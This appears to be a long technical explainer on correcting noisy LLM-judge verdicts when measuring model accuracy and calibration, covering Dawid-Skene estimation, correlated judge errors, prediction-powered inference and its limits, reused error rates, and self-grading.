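Hanada and Futami use the first two rows to show that the verdicts don't determine ECE. The third row follows from the same equation and is more troubling, because the same verdicts could come from a perfectly calibrated model and a poor judge.

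A second judge adds information, because two judges who both track the truth will agree more often than chance. That is still not quite enough. If half the answers are right, two judges with a J of 0.49 each can show the same pattern of agreement as one with a J of 0.96 and another with 0.25. To separate these cases, Hanada and Futami split the answers into a low-confidence group and a high-confidence group. Each group gives three observable numbers, which are the acceptance rate of each judge and the share of answers that both accept. That makes six numbers for six unknowns, namely a and b for each judge and the true accuracy in each group. (Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two medical tests and two populations are enough in the same way.)

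The algebra is short if the two judges have the same error rates and make their errors independently. If each accepts a share r of a group, the share that both accept is then (a + b) × r − a × b, which is a straight line in r. Suppose the tester sees the following:

| Group | Each judge accepts | Both accept |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 41% | 27.1% |
| High confidence | 76% | 65.6% |

The slope of the line is (0.656 − 0.271) / (0.76 − 0.41) = 1.1, so a + b = 1.1. Putting the first row into the formula gives a × b = 1.1 × 0.41 − 0.271 = 0.18. The two numbers with that sum and product are 0.2 and 0.9. Without using any gold labels, the tester gets corrected accuracies of (0.41 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 30% and (0.76 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 80%.

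With three or more judges, the tester doesn't need to split the answers. Three judges can give eight patterns of verdicts, from all accepting to all rejecting, and the frequencies of these patterns determine the overall accuracy and every judge's a and b. The standard method, from Dawid and Skene (1979), starts with guesses for these rates and uses them to calculate the probability that each answer is right. It then re-estimates the rates from those probabilities and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses the method to find unreliable verdicts from language-model judges, but not to measure calibration.

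This depends on three assumptions. First, the judges' error rates don't vary with confidence, which the last section showed is often doubtful. Second, the judges' errors are independent once we know whether the answer is right. For example, if one judge accepts a particular wrong answer, another is no more likely to accept it than any other wrong answer. Third, at least one particular judge is better than chance. The tester has to assume this because swapping "right" and "wrong" throughout would fit the verdicts equally well.

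The judges need to be independent only for estimating the rates a and b. A tester who already knows these rates can correct each judge's verdicts even if the judges always err together. A good fit doesn't show that the judges are independent. With two judges and two groups, or with three judges, the model has as many unknowns as there are observable numbers, so it can fit perfectly even when its assumptions are false. Four judges give 15 independent frequencies for nine unknowns, so a poor fit can reveal a problem.

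### How well the correction works

Hanada and Futami first ran simulations in which all the assumptions held. Three labelers accepted 8% to 18% of negative items and rejected 6% to 16% of positive ones. With 8,000 items, the noise-corrected ECE differed from the true value by about 0.004 on average when the true ECE was 0.08 or 0.09, and by 0.013 when the true ECE was zero. Estimating the error rates from the labelers' agreement worked nearly as well as knowing them. A majority vote did about as well in one of the two miscalibrated cases, because two of three fairly accurate, independent labelers are rarely wrong about the same item.

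They then recalibrated models by adjusting the confidence scores to fit the labels. They trained six kinds of classifier on four real datasets about incomes, credit defaults, mortgages and medical care, and simulated two to four labelers for each. Temperature scaling makes all scores more or less extreme by a single factor, Platt scaling also shifts them, and fixed-bin recalibration replaces each score with the average label in its bin. Average ECE, measured with the original labels, was 0.08 before recalibration.

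| Recalibration method | ECE after fitting to raw verdicts | ECE after fitting to corrected verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Platt scaling | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Fixed bins | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Fitting to the raw verdicts made calibration worse with all three methods, because it pulls the scores toward a + J × m. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.9, for example, it would move a perfectly calibrated score of 0.9 down to 0.83 and one of 0.3 up to 0.41. The correction usually fixed this, but on the medical-care data, temperature scaling raised ECE from 0.107 to 0.121 even with corrected verdicts.

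The hardest test used real human errors from CIFAR-10N, a set of 50,000 small photographs, each labeled by three people. Hanada and Futami reduced the labels to "animal" or "vehicle", took confidence scores from CLIP, an image model, and treated the set's original labels as correct.

| CLIP's scores | ECE, original labels | ECE, average of the three people | Noise-corrected ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
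| Before recalibration | 0.021 | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| Fixed bins fitted to raw labels | 0.044 | 0.005 | 0.047 |
| Fixed bins fitted to corrected labels | 0.005 | 0.043 | 0.005 |

A tester who had only the three people's labels and didn't correct for errors in them would have reported that recalibration reduced ECE from 0.028 to 0.005, when the true error had doubled. The noise-corrected ECE stayed close to the true ECE in all three rows, although nobody had checked whether the assumptions held. This is encouraging, but telling animals from vehicles is easy, and many of the mistakes were probably lapses of attention, which different people make on different pictures. Judges assessing hard answers may well share the same reasons for their mistakes.

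An earlier version of the corrected measure came from medical imaging. In 2024, Penso, Frenkel and Goldberger, in *Confidence Calibration of a Medical Imaging Classification System*, studied how to calibrate a classifier when some of the diagnoses used as labels are wrong. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, gives the details. If a share e of the labels have changed at random to one of the other k − 1 diagnoses, then the accuracy measured in a bin is

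measured accuracy = (1 − e) × m + [ e / (k − 1) ] × (1 − m)

This is the central equation with b = 1 − e and a = e / (k − 1). It needs only one label per image, but the tester must know e or estimate it some other way.

Penso randomly changed 20% of the labels in several datasets and applied temperature scaling. On chest X-rays, one network's calibration error rose from 1.9% to 11.9% with the uncorrected measure and fell to 1.5% with the corrected one. On photographs of skin lesions, another network's error rose from 3.5% to 18.8% without the correction and fell to 3.0% with it.

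The correction failed when Penso estimated the error rates on the full set of X-rays, where more than 60% of images belonged to a single "no finding" class. With 5% of labels wrong, temperature scaling left a calibration error of 12.8% using the corrected measure and 5.9% using the uncorrected one. The corrected measure left an error of 4.3% when given the true error rates. Penso blames the estimation method, which is unreliable when one class dominates. Something similar could happen with a very accurate language model, because a tester would have few wrong answers from which to estimate a.

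### Whether judges make the same mistakes

Language models tend to make the same mistakes, which makes error rates estimated from their agreement less reliable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Some of this agreement may come from tempting wrong options, which would attract independent test-takers too. But the agreement was higher for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

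Kim and colleagues also used some of the models as judges by comparing other models' answers with the judge's own. The judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own, and understated the accuracy of stronger models. So a judge's a and b can depend on which model it is judging, and *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about agents. Error rates measured on one model may therefore not suit another.

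The most direct evidence about panels of judges comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the gold label for each of 1,000 items. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means the judges always err together. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

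9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item on average. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Ambiguity doesn't seem to explain this result, although many of the items are ambiguous and the majority view isn't always the only reasonable one. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes. On a different test, where the judges picked the better of two answers and the labels were more clear-cut, they were worth 2.0. The judges' errors were also correlated among items with the same gold label, which violates an assumption of the Dawid–Skene method. When Kohli used that method to combine the verdicts, it was 70.7% accurate on the main dataset,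 compared with 72.0% for a majority vote. On another dataset it did slightly better than the vote, at 89.5% against 88.7%.

Using judges from different companies helps only a little. In Kohli's data, the average error correlation was 0.39 between developers and about 0.44 within them, and the three most similar pairs all came from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge the same true and false claims. They used this formula for how often two judges accept the same false claim:

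both accept = a₁ × a₂ + ρ × √( a₁(1 − a₁) × a₂(1 − a₂) )

Here ρ is the correlation between the two judges' errors on false claims, which averaged 0.25 for the models' written verdicts. At that correlation, two judges that each accept 20% of wrong answers would both accept 8% of them, twice the 4% expected if their errors were independent. Gorbett and colleagues also trained probes on the models' activations. For one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

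Suppose the two judges from the earlier example, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.9, now make errors that have a correlation of 0.4, both on right answers and on wrong ones. Each judge still accepts 41% of the low-confidence answers and 76% of the high-confidence ones, but the shares that both accept rise to 32.7% and 69.8%. The tester, assuming independence, takes the extra agreement as a sign that the judges are more accurate and estimates a = 0.11 and b = 0.95.

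| | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 30% | 80% |
| Reported by each judge | 41% | 76% |
| Corrected, independent errors | 30% | 80% |
| Corrected, error correlation 0.4 | 36% | 78% |

The correction still removes nearly half of the bias here, but it removes less as the correlation grows. If the two judges always gave the same verdicts, the estimates would be a = 0 and b = 1, and the tester would conclude that both judges were perfect.

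Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial check for shared errors that needs no gold labels. They ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and two models that each accept both share an error. After adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models' written verdicts both accepted. A tester could do something similar by showing judges two incompatible answers to the same question. If two judges often accept both answers, they share many false acceptances, and the tester can compare how often this happens with the rate expected if their errors were independent. A low rate is only weak evidence against shared errors, because two judges that accept the same wrong answer and reject the right one never contradict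 themselves.

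## Combining a few human labels with many judge verdicts

Estimating a judge's error rates without gold labels works only if judges err independently, and they usually don't. A tester who can pay for a hundred or so human labels can more safely use them to measure the judge's bias, then correct for that bias in the judge's verdicts on the other answers. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. It doesn't require knowing why the judge errs, but it saves fewer human labels than one might hope, and it saves the fewest among the tested model's most confident answers.

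### The estimator

The tester draws n answers at random and gets both a gold label and a judge's verdict for each. Another N answers get only the verdict. Coding "right" as 1 and "wrong" as 0, the estimate is

accuracy = (mean verdict on the N answers) + (mean of gold label − verdict on the n answers)

Suppose a judge accepts 76% of 5,000 answers. People label another 100 and find 84 right, while the judge accepts 79 of the same 100. The judge was 5 points too strict on this sample, so the estimated accuracy is 76 + 5 = 81%. The human labels alone would have given 84%, but the judge accepted 79% of the sample and 76% of the other answers, which suggests that the sample was a little easier than average. The combined estimate adjusts for this difference.

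The judge's average error appears in both terms with opposite signs, so the estimate is unbiased for any judge. Its variance is

Var(verdict) / N + Var(gold label − verdict) / n

Verdicts cost little, so a tester can collect enough of them to make the first term tiny. The second term depends on the number of human labels, and adding verdicts doesn't reduce it. With human labels alone, the variance would be Var(gold label) / n, so the verdicts help only if the difference between label and verdict varies less than the label itself. With a poor judge it varies more, and the tester is better off using only the human labels.

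A weight λ solves this problem:

accuracy = (mean gold label on the n) + λ × (mean verdict on the N − mean verdict on the n)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the plain version. The variance is smallest at

λ = Cov(gold label, verdict) / [ (1 + n/N) × Var(verdict) ]

With this λ, the estimate is never less precise than the human labels alone, apart from a small cost for having to estimate λ. Consider again the judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the model's true accuracy is 80%, the best λ is about 0.6, and the estimate in the example becomes 84 − 0.6 × 3 = 82%. The plain version happened to land closer to the truth here, but the weighted one has a smaller error on average:

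| Method, with 100 human labels and 5,000 verdicts | Standard error | Human labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 4.0 points | 100 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction, error rates from the 100 labels | 4.7 points | 73 |
| Prediction-powered, plain | 3.5 points | 131 |
| Prediction-powered, weighted | 3.0 points | 173 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that the last three methods come in this order in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. The Rogan–Gladen correction does badly because it uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, even though the same labels also show how often the model is right.

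*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* works out when the Rogan–Gladen correction beats human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85% (a Youden's J of 0.71), even in the best case, where half the answers are right. If both are 90%, the correction helps only when the model's accuracy is between 17% and 83%. None of seven judges met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier comparison task.

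### Why the saving is at most half

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how much any method of this type could save. They proved that no unbiased estimator built from such data has a lower variance than the weighted version with the best λ. Even with unlimited verdicts, each human label does the work of at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between gold labels and verdicts. A correlation of 0.5 gives a factor of 1.33. A factor of 2, which halves the number of labels needed, takes a correlation of 0.71, and a factor of 10 takes 0.95.

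Their main theorem is that ρ² cannot exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with the gold labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model answers correctly. In that case, an unbiased correction can save at most half of the human labels. This condition is likely to hold when a new model is better than the judge and grading is about as hard as answering.

To see where the limit comes from, suppose that 90 of 100 answers are right and the judge makes ten mistakes. The most useful such judge rejects all ten wrong answers and ten right ones, so half of its rejections are mistaken. Here ρ² is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. A judge that accepts all 100 answers also makes ten mistakes, but its verdicts don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the model and the judge improve at the same pace, ρ² for the most useful judge rises toward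 0.5 but never exceeds it.

A judge can save more human labels if it makes fewer mistakes than the model, which could happen when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. The limit is a factor of 2 divided by the ratio of the judge's mistakes to the model's, so a judge that makes half as many mistakes can save at most a factor of 4. The theorem also assumes that the tester picks the answers to label uniformly at random, so choosing them more cleverly could save somewhat more.

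In practice the savings were usually below the limit. Dorner and colleagues used the published answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Each judge answered the questions itself and accepted a model's answer if the two matched. The factor stayed below 2, often well below, even when GPT-4 judged the somewhat weaker Llama-3-70B. The exception was when the strongest models of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, where experts had chosen the better of two chatbot replies, GPT-4's choices gave factors close to 2 for some of the six models but never above 2.

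It always helped to replace the yes-or-no verdict with the probability that the judge, Llama-3.1-405B, gave to the model's answer. The factor rose slightly above 2 for Llama-3-70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5.

### What high agreement leaves open

Developers often justify a judge by its agreement with people. A judge with 95% agreement is wrong on 5% of answers, and if all those errors go in the same direction, the measured accuracy is 5 points too high or too low. In the worst case, the judge overstates one model's accuracy by 5 points and understates another's by 5, so the tester can be sure of the ranking only if the two differ by more than 10 points. To be sure of the ranking when models differ by 2 points, the tester would need agreement above 99% on both.

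Errors like this are likely when the judge is weaker than the models it grades. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each correctly answers every question the judge would, plus some more. Every extra right answer contradicts the judge and counts as wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score. In the MMLU data, Llama-3-70B answered 79% of the questions correctly, but using its answers as the key put the ten best models in the wrong order.

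High agreement also doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and also 90% of wrong ones. If the model is right 90% of the time, the judge's verdicts give an accuracy of 90%, which is correct, and they agree with the gold labels on 82% of answers. But the judge's J and the correlation between its verdicts and the gold labels are both zero. The tester can't know that the 90% is correct without human labels, and measuring the judge's bias takes as many of them as measuring the accuracy directly.

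### Error rates borrowed from another model

Prediction-powered inference requires human labels for answers from the model under test. A tester who compares many models might prefer to measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, James Fiedler tested this shortcut on two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with questions from MMLU-Pro. Two larger models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and judged whether it led to the right answer. The gold labels came from the MMLU-Pro answer key.

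Fiedler set aside a third of the questions, 239 in biology and 430 in mathematics, to estimate the judges' error rates. The shortcut applied the error rates measured on Qwen's answers to both models. The lower part of the table shows Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

| | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 | Mathematics, Mistral Large | Mathematics, Gemma 4 |
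|---|---|---|---|---|
| J on Gemma 3's answers | 0.09 (−0.06 to 0.25) | 0.18 (0.03 to 0.34) | 0.40 (0.30 to 0.49) | 0.64 (0.55 to 0.73) |
| J on Qwen's answers | 0.38 (0.28 to 0.49) | 0.53 (0.42 to 0.64) | 0.52 (0.42 to 0.61) | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.76) |
| Difference in J | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) | −0.35 (−0.51 to −0.19) | −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.02) | −0.03 (−0.14 to 0.08) |
| True difference in accuracy | +4.8 | +4.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
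| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) |
| Corrected with each model's own rates, twice the labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.8 (−8.6 to 7.2) |
| Prediction-powered, weighted | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | +13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | −0.8 (−8.3 to 6.0) |

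In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model by 4.8 points, but the corrected estimate put it behind by 33 or 22 points, with an interval far from zero. The raw difference already had the wrong sign. When the correction uses the same judge error rates for both models, it divides the raw difference by J, so it can't reverse a wrong sign and makes the error bigger.

The cause was that the judges treated the two models differently. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Gemma 4 also accepted 75% of Gemma 3's right answers, so the reason probably lies in how Gemma 3 wrote its answers and not in a quirk of one judge. If b and a are the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, and m is the true accuracy of the new model, borrowing the old model's rates shifts the estimated accuracy by

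[ m × (b_new − b_old) + (1 − m) × (a_new − a_old) ] / J_old

For Mistral Large in biology, this comes to about −46 points. The shortcut estimated Gemma 3's accuracy at 24% when its true accuracy was 77%, and the rest of that 53-point gap came from chance.

Fiedler proposes two warning signs: a low J and a difference in J between the models, particularly if the interval for that difference excludes zero. Both were clear in biology. In mathematics, J was moderate and the intervals for the difference included zero, yet the shortcut still made Gemma 3 look clearly worse when the two models were almost tied. Fiedler therefore treats the absence of these signs as necessary but not sufficient for reusing error rates.

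The difference in J also can't detect a shift that affects right and wrong answers equally. If a judge is 10 points less likely to accept the new model's answers, whether right or wrong, J stays the same, but the formula above gives an error of −0.1 / J, or −14 points for a J of 0.7. Something close to this happened in engineering, another MMLU-Pro subject. Mistral Large rejected 80% of Qwen's wrong answers but 64% of Gemma 3's, a clear difference. Its J also differed by 0.10, but the interval for that difference included zero. The shortcut put Gemma 3 ahead by 20.8 points (12.2 to 31.9) when the true lead was 1.2. It would be safer to compare the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately, as well as J. Either check needs gold labels for both models, which removes much of the saving from reuse.

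The weighted prediction-powered estimate used half of the set-aside questions for each model, so it needed no more labels than the shortcut. It did well in mathematics. In biology it had the right sign but overestimated the size of the difference, and with Mistral Large its interval did not contain the true difference. Because J is so low, λ is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the labeled questions, on which Gemma 3 probably did unusually well by chance. Reusing the prediction-powered correction for a new model doesn't fix the shortcut either, because the estimate stays unbiased only if λ is 1/J, which turns the estimator into the Rogan–Gladen correction.

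### How much combining has saved

The largest recent test, *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026), found that using judge verdicts barely reduced the number of human labels needed. It compared 33 judge configurations with workers experienced in the relevant occupation, who had rated AI responses to workplace tasks from 1 to 9, where 7 means usable without edits. Workers rated 61.1% of the 4,501 test responses at 7 or higher. Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 3.0%, Llama-3.3-70B for 97.9%, and the median configuration for 43.9%.

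Correcting these averages was easy. When Lyu and Thompson fitted the judges' scores to the workers' verdicts of acceptable or not, the error in the overall acceptance rate fell to at most 0.1 points. But a constant fitted to the same labels, without any judge, did just as well, so the improvement came from the human labels.

They then hid most of the workers' ratings and tried to estimate the overall averages from the remaining ratings and the judges' scores. With raw scores and a tuned weight, the standard error was between 0.96 and 1.02 times that of human ratings alone. With the weight λ fixed at 1, it was up to 1.8 times as large, which at worst is equivalent to discarding more than two-thirds of the human ratings. When they recalibrated the scores on the labeled responses beforehand, the intervals were wider than with human ratings alone at every budget they tried. The judges could add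 little because even the best judge's scores accounted for only 8.5% of the variance in workers' ratings. By the formula for the limit, 100 human ratings combined with those scores could be at most as precise as 100 / (1 − 0.085), or about 109, human ratings alone.

Only one worker rated each response, so some of the weak correlation reflects disagreement among workers rather than judge errors. If several workers had rated each response, their average would probably have correlated better with the judges' scores. Factual answers with a clear answer key should also give higher correlations than opinions about workplace quality.

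Weak judges gave a similar result on Chatbot Arena. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. The judges' J was between 0.14 and 0.46. With 41 to 49 human votes per comparison, the weighted method's 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide, much narrower than the Rogan–Gladen correction's 76 to 96 points. But the textbook formula gives intervals of at most 26 points from the human votes alone, so the judge verdicts do not seem to have reduced the number of human votes needed.

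Combining human labels with judge verdicts did help in other studies. Dorner and colleagues reviewed earlier applications with language-model judges and found consistent gains, though these rarely exceeded 50% and never reached 100%. A 50% gain means that 100 human labels combined with judge verdicts give an estimate as precise as 150 human labels alone. A 2018 study that used the same idea with word-overlap scorers gained about 10%.

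The theorem covers only unbiased estimators, so one way around it is to accept a little bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* restricts the judge's error rates to a range that the human labels make plausible, then estimates those rates and the model's failure rate together. On a test of unsafe replies, this cut the mean squared error by about 9% relative to other combining methods. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence, with separate error rates for each group, cut it by more than 30% when labels were scarce. In the paper's theoretical comparison with human labels alone, each human label would be as informative as 1 + (N/n) × ρ² labels if the tester knew the judge's error rates exactly. That number grows without limit as verdicts are added. In practice the tester has to estimate the rates, and fixing them at slightly wrong values leaves a bias that more data doesn't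 remove.

A panel of judges may also correlate better with the gold labels than any single judge. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, fitted weights for whole panels on labeled comparisons between two answers. On RewardBench 2, using all 174 judges gave better probabilities than using the five most accurate, with a log loss (a penalty for confident errors) of 0.006 against 0.013. Weak judges helped because the fitting can correct a stable bias. A judge that is wrong 70% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, once the tester knows to reverse its verdicts. But fitting the panel took about 930 labels, half of the set. The tester also needs separate labels to measure the panel's remaining bias, because the fit can make that bias look like zero on the labels it used.

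### Inside a confidence bin

These results all concern accuracy. The accuracy in a confidence bin is accuracy on a subset of the answers, so the estimator works there too, with n and N counting only the answers in that bin. The tester then compares the estimated accuracy with the bin's mean confidence, which is known exactly.

This approach doesn't require the judge to have the same error rates at every confidence level. In an earlier example, a judge accepted every right answer but rejected 60% of wrong answers at high confidence and 90% at low confidence. The true accuracies were 80% and 50%, but its verdicts gave 88% and 55%. With 100 gold labels in each group, the tester can see that the verdicts overestimate accuracy by about 8 points at high confidence and 5 at low confidence, and can subtract the error from each group's figure.

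The drawback is that each bin needs its own labels. With 200 labels in ten bins, each bin has only about 20. There are two obvious ways to pool labels across bins, and each adds an assumption.

A tester could estimate the judge's average bias from all the labels and apply it to every bin. This assumes that the bias is the same in every bin, which is usually false even for a judge with constant error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows the problem for labeled and unlabeled sets that differ in accuracy, and confidence bins differ in accuracy by design. If the labeled answers have accuracy L and the bin has accuracy m, the plain estimator gives, on average,

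J × m + (1 − J) × L

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives half its answers at 90% confidence and half at 30%, so that L is 60%. With a J of 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81% in the 90% bin and 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 60 = 39% in the 30% bin. The overall estimate is still the correct 60%, but the model looks overconfident by 9 points in the 90% bin and underconfident by 9 points in the 30% bin.

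The other way is to pool the labels to estimate the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, then apply the Rogan–Gladen correction in each bin. This allows accuracy to differ between bins but requires the acceptance rates to be the same in all of them. It is Fiedler's shortcut applied to bins instead of models. For the judge that was more lenient at high confidence, the pooled rate for accepting wrong answers would be 13/70, or 19%, and the corrected accuracies would be 85% and 45% instead of the true 80% and 50%. A model that stated 85% and 45% confidence would seem perfectly calibrated despite being off by five percentage points in each bin.

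The tester can safely calculate λ for a bin from the labels in the other bins. Any weight chosen without looking at a bin's own labels leaves the estimate for that bin unbiased, so a poor choice only makes the estimate less precise.

The theorem applies within each bin as well, and its condition is easiest to meet where the model is most accurate. For the judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, with unlimited verdicts:

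| True accuracy in the bin | Judge's agreement with gold labels | 100 human labels do the work of |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 198 |
| 70% | 87% | 193 |
| 90% | 89% | 145 |
| 95% | 89.5% | 125 |
| 99% | 89.9% | 105 |

Further down the table, the judge agrees with human labels more often but becomes less useful. When 99% of answers are right, nearly all of the judge's rejections are mistaken. Overconfidence does the most harm at the top of the confidence scale, where this judge is hardly worth running. A judge that accepts 99% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones would still be valuable when 95% of answers are right. Combined with its verdicts, 100 human labels would give an estimate as precise as about 456 labels alone.

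The tester must pick a random sample of answers from each bin for people to label. If people label only the answers on which two judges disagree, for example, the measured bias won't apply to the rest. The share labeled can differ between bins, as long as the tester weights each bin by its full size when combining them. The human labels must also be correct. The method moves the estimate toward them, so errors like those in the answer key of Humanity's Last Exam would carry over into it.

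The bin also needs enough labels for the interval to be reliable. Suppose the judge and the human agree on all 20 labeled answers in a bin. The plain estimator's correction is then zero, and the standard formula gives it zero variance. But a judge that errs on 10% of answers would agree with the human on all 20 about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), and its errors could shift the bin's estimated accuracy by up to 10 points. When labels are this scarce, two or three wide bins are therefore more useful than ten narrow ones.

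For the same reason, combining human labels with judge verdicts reduces the inflation of ECE but doesn't remove it. If a calibrated model states 0.8 and 200 human labels are spread over ten bins, the human labels alone give an expected ECE of about 0.07. Adding verdicts from the judge in the table lowers the expected ECE to about 0.05, which is still above the true value of zero.

Since the Brier score needs no bins, a tester can use every human label for a single estimate of it. With c for the confidence score, the estimator becomes

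Brier = mean of (c − verdict)² on the N answers + mean of (gold label − verdict) × (1 − 2c) on the n answers

When the judge wrongly accepts an answer given with 0.9 confidence, the mistake adds 0.8 to the sum used to compute the second mean, while the same mistake at 0.5 confidence adds nothing. The estimate is therefore most sensitive to the judge's mistakes on answers with very high or very low confidence. A tester who can choose which answers to label should label more answers at those extremes and weight each label to correct for the uneven sampling.

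## When the model assesses its own answers

Correcting a judge's verdicts takes human labels, so a tester who has none may let the model grade itself. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at an average confidence of 95%, then reviews them and approves 95, but only 60 are right. Accuracy is 95% by the model's own labels, so there appears to be no calibration gap. Measured against gold labels, the model is overconfident by 35 points.

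The self-assessed labels show only that the model's reviews match its stated confidence. They would look the same if 95 of the answers were right. If the model approved all 60 right answers, it also approved 35 of the 40 wrong ones, so its specificity is 12.5% and its Youden's J is 0.125. Such verdicts add very little even when combined with human labels. By the formula from the last section, 100 human labels plus any number of these verdicts are about as informative as 109 human labels alone.

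The result can look even better when the label comes from the confidence score itself. If a tester approves every answer with a P(True) above 0.5 and rejects the rest, every approved answer has a higher score than every rejected one, so AUROC is exactly 1. ECE then falls as the scores become more extreme, which makes the model look better calibrated. Answers scored 0.8 are all approved, so the model seems underconfident by 20 points, but at 0.99 the gap is only 1 point.

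Qwen3-4B produced such scores when *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) asked it whether each of its trivia answers was correct and computed the probability of "Yes" as a share of "Yes" and "No" combined. The score was below 0.1 for 25% of the answers and at least 0.9 for about 69%. Using a cutoff of 0.5 to label the answers as correct or incorrect would have given an accuracy of 69% to 75% and an ECE of at most about 0.10. According to the answer key, accuracy was 54% and ECE was 0.255. At least a third of the model's wrong answers scored 0.9 or higher.

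### Choosing between two of its own solutions

*Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (Woo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this circularity by taking the labels from other models. The study tested 13 models on mathematics, common sense and questions that invite popular misconceptions. Each model wrote two solutions to every problem, one by a standard method and one by a more creative one. It then received both in random order, chose the better one and stated its confidence from 0% to 100%. Three judges (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Amazon Nova Premier and DeepSeek-R1) had the correct final answer and compared the same two solutions. Their majority choice became the label.

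Across 17,420 choices, mean confidence was only half a percentage point higher when the model's choice matched the judges' than when it didn't. In 21 of the 52 pairings of 13 models with four datasets, the model was more confident when it was wrong. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, we would expect about 26.

A small difference in means doesn't always imply poor ranking, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. But for one model, JiuZhang3.0-7B, the published figures are detailed enough to estimate an AUROC of about 0.54, so its confidence was a poor guide to which choices to trust.

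### How an average hides large errors

JiuZhang was also the best calibrated of six models that Woo and colleagues compared on ECE, with 0.199 against 0.260 for the larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. On their own measure the order was reversed, and Qwen scored 0.209 against JiuZhang's 0.019. The explanation is that nearly all of JiuZhang's choices fall into two groups:

| Stated confidence | Share of choices | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
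|---|---|---|---|
| About 50% | 53.9% | 49.4% | 0.6 points |
| About 98.5% | 44.3% | 58.3% | 40.2 points |

Averaged over both groups, confidence is about 72% and accuracy about 53%, a gap of less than 20 points. For someone who acts only on the choices with near-certain confidence, the gap is 40 points.

More than half of the choices are close to coin tosses that the model correctly rates at 50%, and these dilute the error from the rest. Woo and colleagues call this cancellation, but errors cancel only when they point in opposite directions, and JiuZhang is overconfident in both groups. Errors would cancel if a model stated 75% confidence in every answer and was right on 90% of factual questions and 60% of mathematics problems. With equal numbers of each, mean confidence and accuracy would both be 75%, so ECE would be zero even though the model was off by 15 points on each subject.

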